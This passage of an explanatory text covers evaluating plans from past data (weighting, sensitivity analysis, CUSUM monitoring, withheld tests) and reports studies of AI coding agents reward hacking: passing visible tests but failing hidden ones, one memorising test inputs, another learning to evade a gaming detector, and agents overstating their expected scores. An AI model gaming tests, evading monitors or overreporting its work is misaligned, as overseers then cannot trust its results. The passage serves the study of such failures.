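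Inverse probability weighting avoids the problem if past decisions were partly random. The evaluator looks only at refugees whose actual placement matched the plan, and gives more weight to less likely matches. This needs no model of employment, but it discards most of the data. With 1,000 refugees and 43 equally likely places, about 23 would match. If a third of refugees normally find work, 23 people are too few to distinguish a gain of 22% from no gain.

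In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, re-estimated the real gains in this way. They also used an augmented version, which corrects a model's predictions using its errors in the matching cases. The gains stayed about the same size, and most of the estimates were statistically significant. So although the simulation shows that a false gain can pass the usual checks, the gains from matching real refugees may well be genuine.

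### How strong a hidden influence would have to be

An evaluator who cannot rule out a hidden influence can still calculate how strong it would have to be to change the decision. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose the dispatcher suspects, before the first morning, that each van beyond the usual 5 on road A might slow everyone there by k minutes. Sending n vans on road A is then worse than the old split if k is greater than 10/n.

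| Vans on road A | Predicted saving (van-minutes) | Slowdown per extra van that cancels it (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 150 | 0.50 |

The plan with the largest predicted saving is also the easiest to overturn. The dispatcher can see the danger without knowing that k, the delay per van, is actually 2 minutes. Half a minute would be enough to overturn the plan, and a delay that long is plausible on a narrow road.

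When an estimate comes from past data, the evaluator can calculate the bias from leaving out a variable by multiplying the variable's effect by its average difference between the groups, a result Hausman credits to Henri Theil. Suppose drivers who use a new app deliver 6 more parcels a day than other drivers, but also have two more years of experience on average. Experience would have to add 3 parcels a day for each year to explain the whole difference. If the company knows that each year adds only about half a parcel a day, experience explains about 1 of the 6.

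The required safety margin grows when a planner compares many plans. Jia and colleagues derive a bound for models whose random errors have a typical size σ. For 95% confidence that the model will rank a good plan above a single bad one, the bound requires a real difference of 5.9σ between them. With 9,000 bad plans, it requires 10.1σ. The bound is cautious, but it assumes that the errors are unrelated to the plans' real quality. An omission that makes bad plans in particular look better would violate that assumption.

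Sensitivity analysis can test for an influence only after somebody has thought of it and guessed its form. If road A flowed freely with up to 12 vans and then jammed completely, a calculation that assumed a steady slowdown would make sending 13 look safer than it is.

### Monitoring after the decision

A plan may cause delayed harm or remove a benefit that arises only under certain conditions. These effects may appear only once the plan is in use, and other changes can hide them. The company that stopped servicing its vans could have kept servicing 20 of them, chosen at random. Bad weather and busy seasons would affect both groups, so a lasting difference between them would probably be due to the servicing.

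The comparison has to run long enough for the slowest harm to appear, and the two groups must not affect each other. If a new plan crowds road A, it also delays the comparison vans on that road. The Google Maps experiment avoided this by changing the routing for a whole city on alternate days. That works for congestion, which clears overnight, but not for wear on a bridge, which carries over to the next day.

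The evaluator also needs a rule for deciding when a run of bad results is more than bad luck. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the weeks are independent. Sequential methods account for repeated checks. One of the oldest, the cumulative sum, keeps a running total. Each week it adds the result minus the prediction, subtracts a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

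For the unserviced vans, the model predicts that 1 van will be out of action each week, but the actual numbers in weeks 1 to 5 are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the running total is 0, 0.5, 2, 4.5 and then 8, so the alarm comes in week 5, while the company is still gaining from the new policy. A manager who waited until fewer vans were working than under the old policy would notice nothing until week 7. A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but also more false alarms.

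An alarm can go off only after the harm affects something the company measures, so a dispatcher worried about the bridge has to inspect it as well as time the vans. Rare failures also take time to appear. If a plan fails once in every 1,000 uses, a trial of 100 uses has a 90% chance of showing no failure, and a trial of 3,000 uses still has a 5% chance.

Monitoring an AI agent often means having a second program check its work for signs of gaming. This monitor may detect only the tricks it was trained on. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 examples from eleven public datasets and withholds entire datasets during training to measure how well monitors work on unfamiliar sources.

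### Why a test loses force when planners are selected to pass it

A test can work well on a finished plan but fail when the planner uses it during the search. Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate plans, and only the 100 with the highest predicted scores exploit an omission. A test catches 90% of the exploiting plans and never rejects a sound one. If the evaluator tests only the plan the planner has chosen, the test has a 90% chance of catching the problem. But if the planner tests all the candidates and takes the highest-scoring one that passes, about 10 exploiting plans will pass, and it will almost certainly choose one of them. Even if the test caught 99% of exploiting plans, at least one would pass 63% of the time, assuming the test's misses are independent.

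The same thing happens more slowly if an evaluator repeatedly rejects a plan and asks for the next best one. A failed test is more useful as a reason to look for the missing dependency and correct the model.

*HackTrace* (2026) penalised a coding agent during training when a detector found gaming in the text of its output, and the agent learned to evade the detector. Training with a detector that used the agent's internal activity produced the least cheating, and that detector could still recognise shortcuts in the trained agent's work. A test may therefore remain useful for longer if the planner cannot easily change the signal without changing its behaviour. *HackTrace* did not try the internal-activity detector against attackers who deliberately adapt to it.

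### Tests kept out of the selection

It is safer to withhold some tests from the planner and from everyone who chooses between its plans. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as real users would.

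The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the withheld ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search strategies. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000, but task size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings they widened it.

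Zhao and colleagues treat the gap between visible and hidden test scores as a measure of reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) objects that a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without cheating. Results from Cole and colleagues support that objection. Their agents scored 18 points higher on visible cases than on hidden ones, but only 38 of 2,912 runs contained an attempt to cheat. An honest program can also fail in conditions that its author never considered, so the visible score can be too high whether or not the program cheated.

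When Cole and colleagues asked the agents to forecast their hidden scores, the forecasts were 21 points too high on average. The researchers also gave agents an extra hour on two tasks and told some of them to keep their old solution unless a change did better on the visible cases. These agents kept the old solution more often, 18% of the time instead of 3%, but their hidden scores were no better. The checks used the same visible cases as before, so they missed the same problems.

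Visible scores were still useful for comparing solutions. An evaluator who picked the best of eight attempts by their scores on the visible cases would get about half the improvement possible from picking by scores on the hidden cases. But visible scores were less useful for identifying the best attempt on tasks where they were more inflated.

Withheld tests add less when the cheating is easy to recognise. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared withheld tests with a language model that read the agents' code. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and the withheld tests improved detection only slightly. The programming problems came from a benchmark of short programs, which may explain why withheld tests were less useful than in Zhao and colleagues' study.

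A withheld test also becomes less reliable once developers use it to choose between versions, because the optimizer's curse then applies again. For a fair estimate after that, they need another test that they have never used to choose anything.

The conditions a withheld test covers matter as much as its secrecy. Cole and colleagues found a gap of about 11 points when the hidden cases resembled the visible ones, and about 24 when they were designed to differ. If the dispatcher had withheld half of the log, the software's model would still have passed perfectly, because the withheld mornings also had 5 vans on road A.
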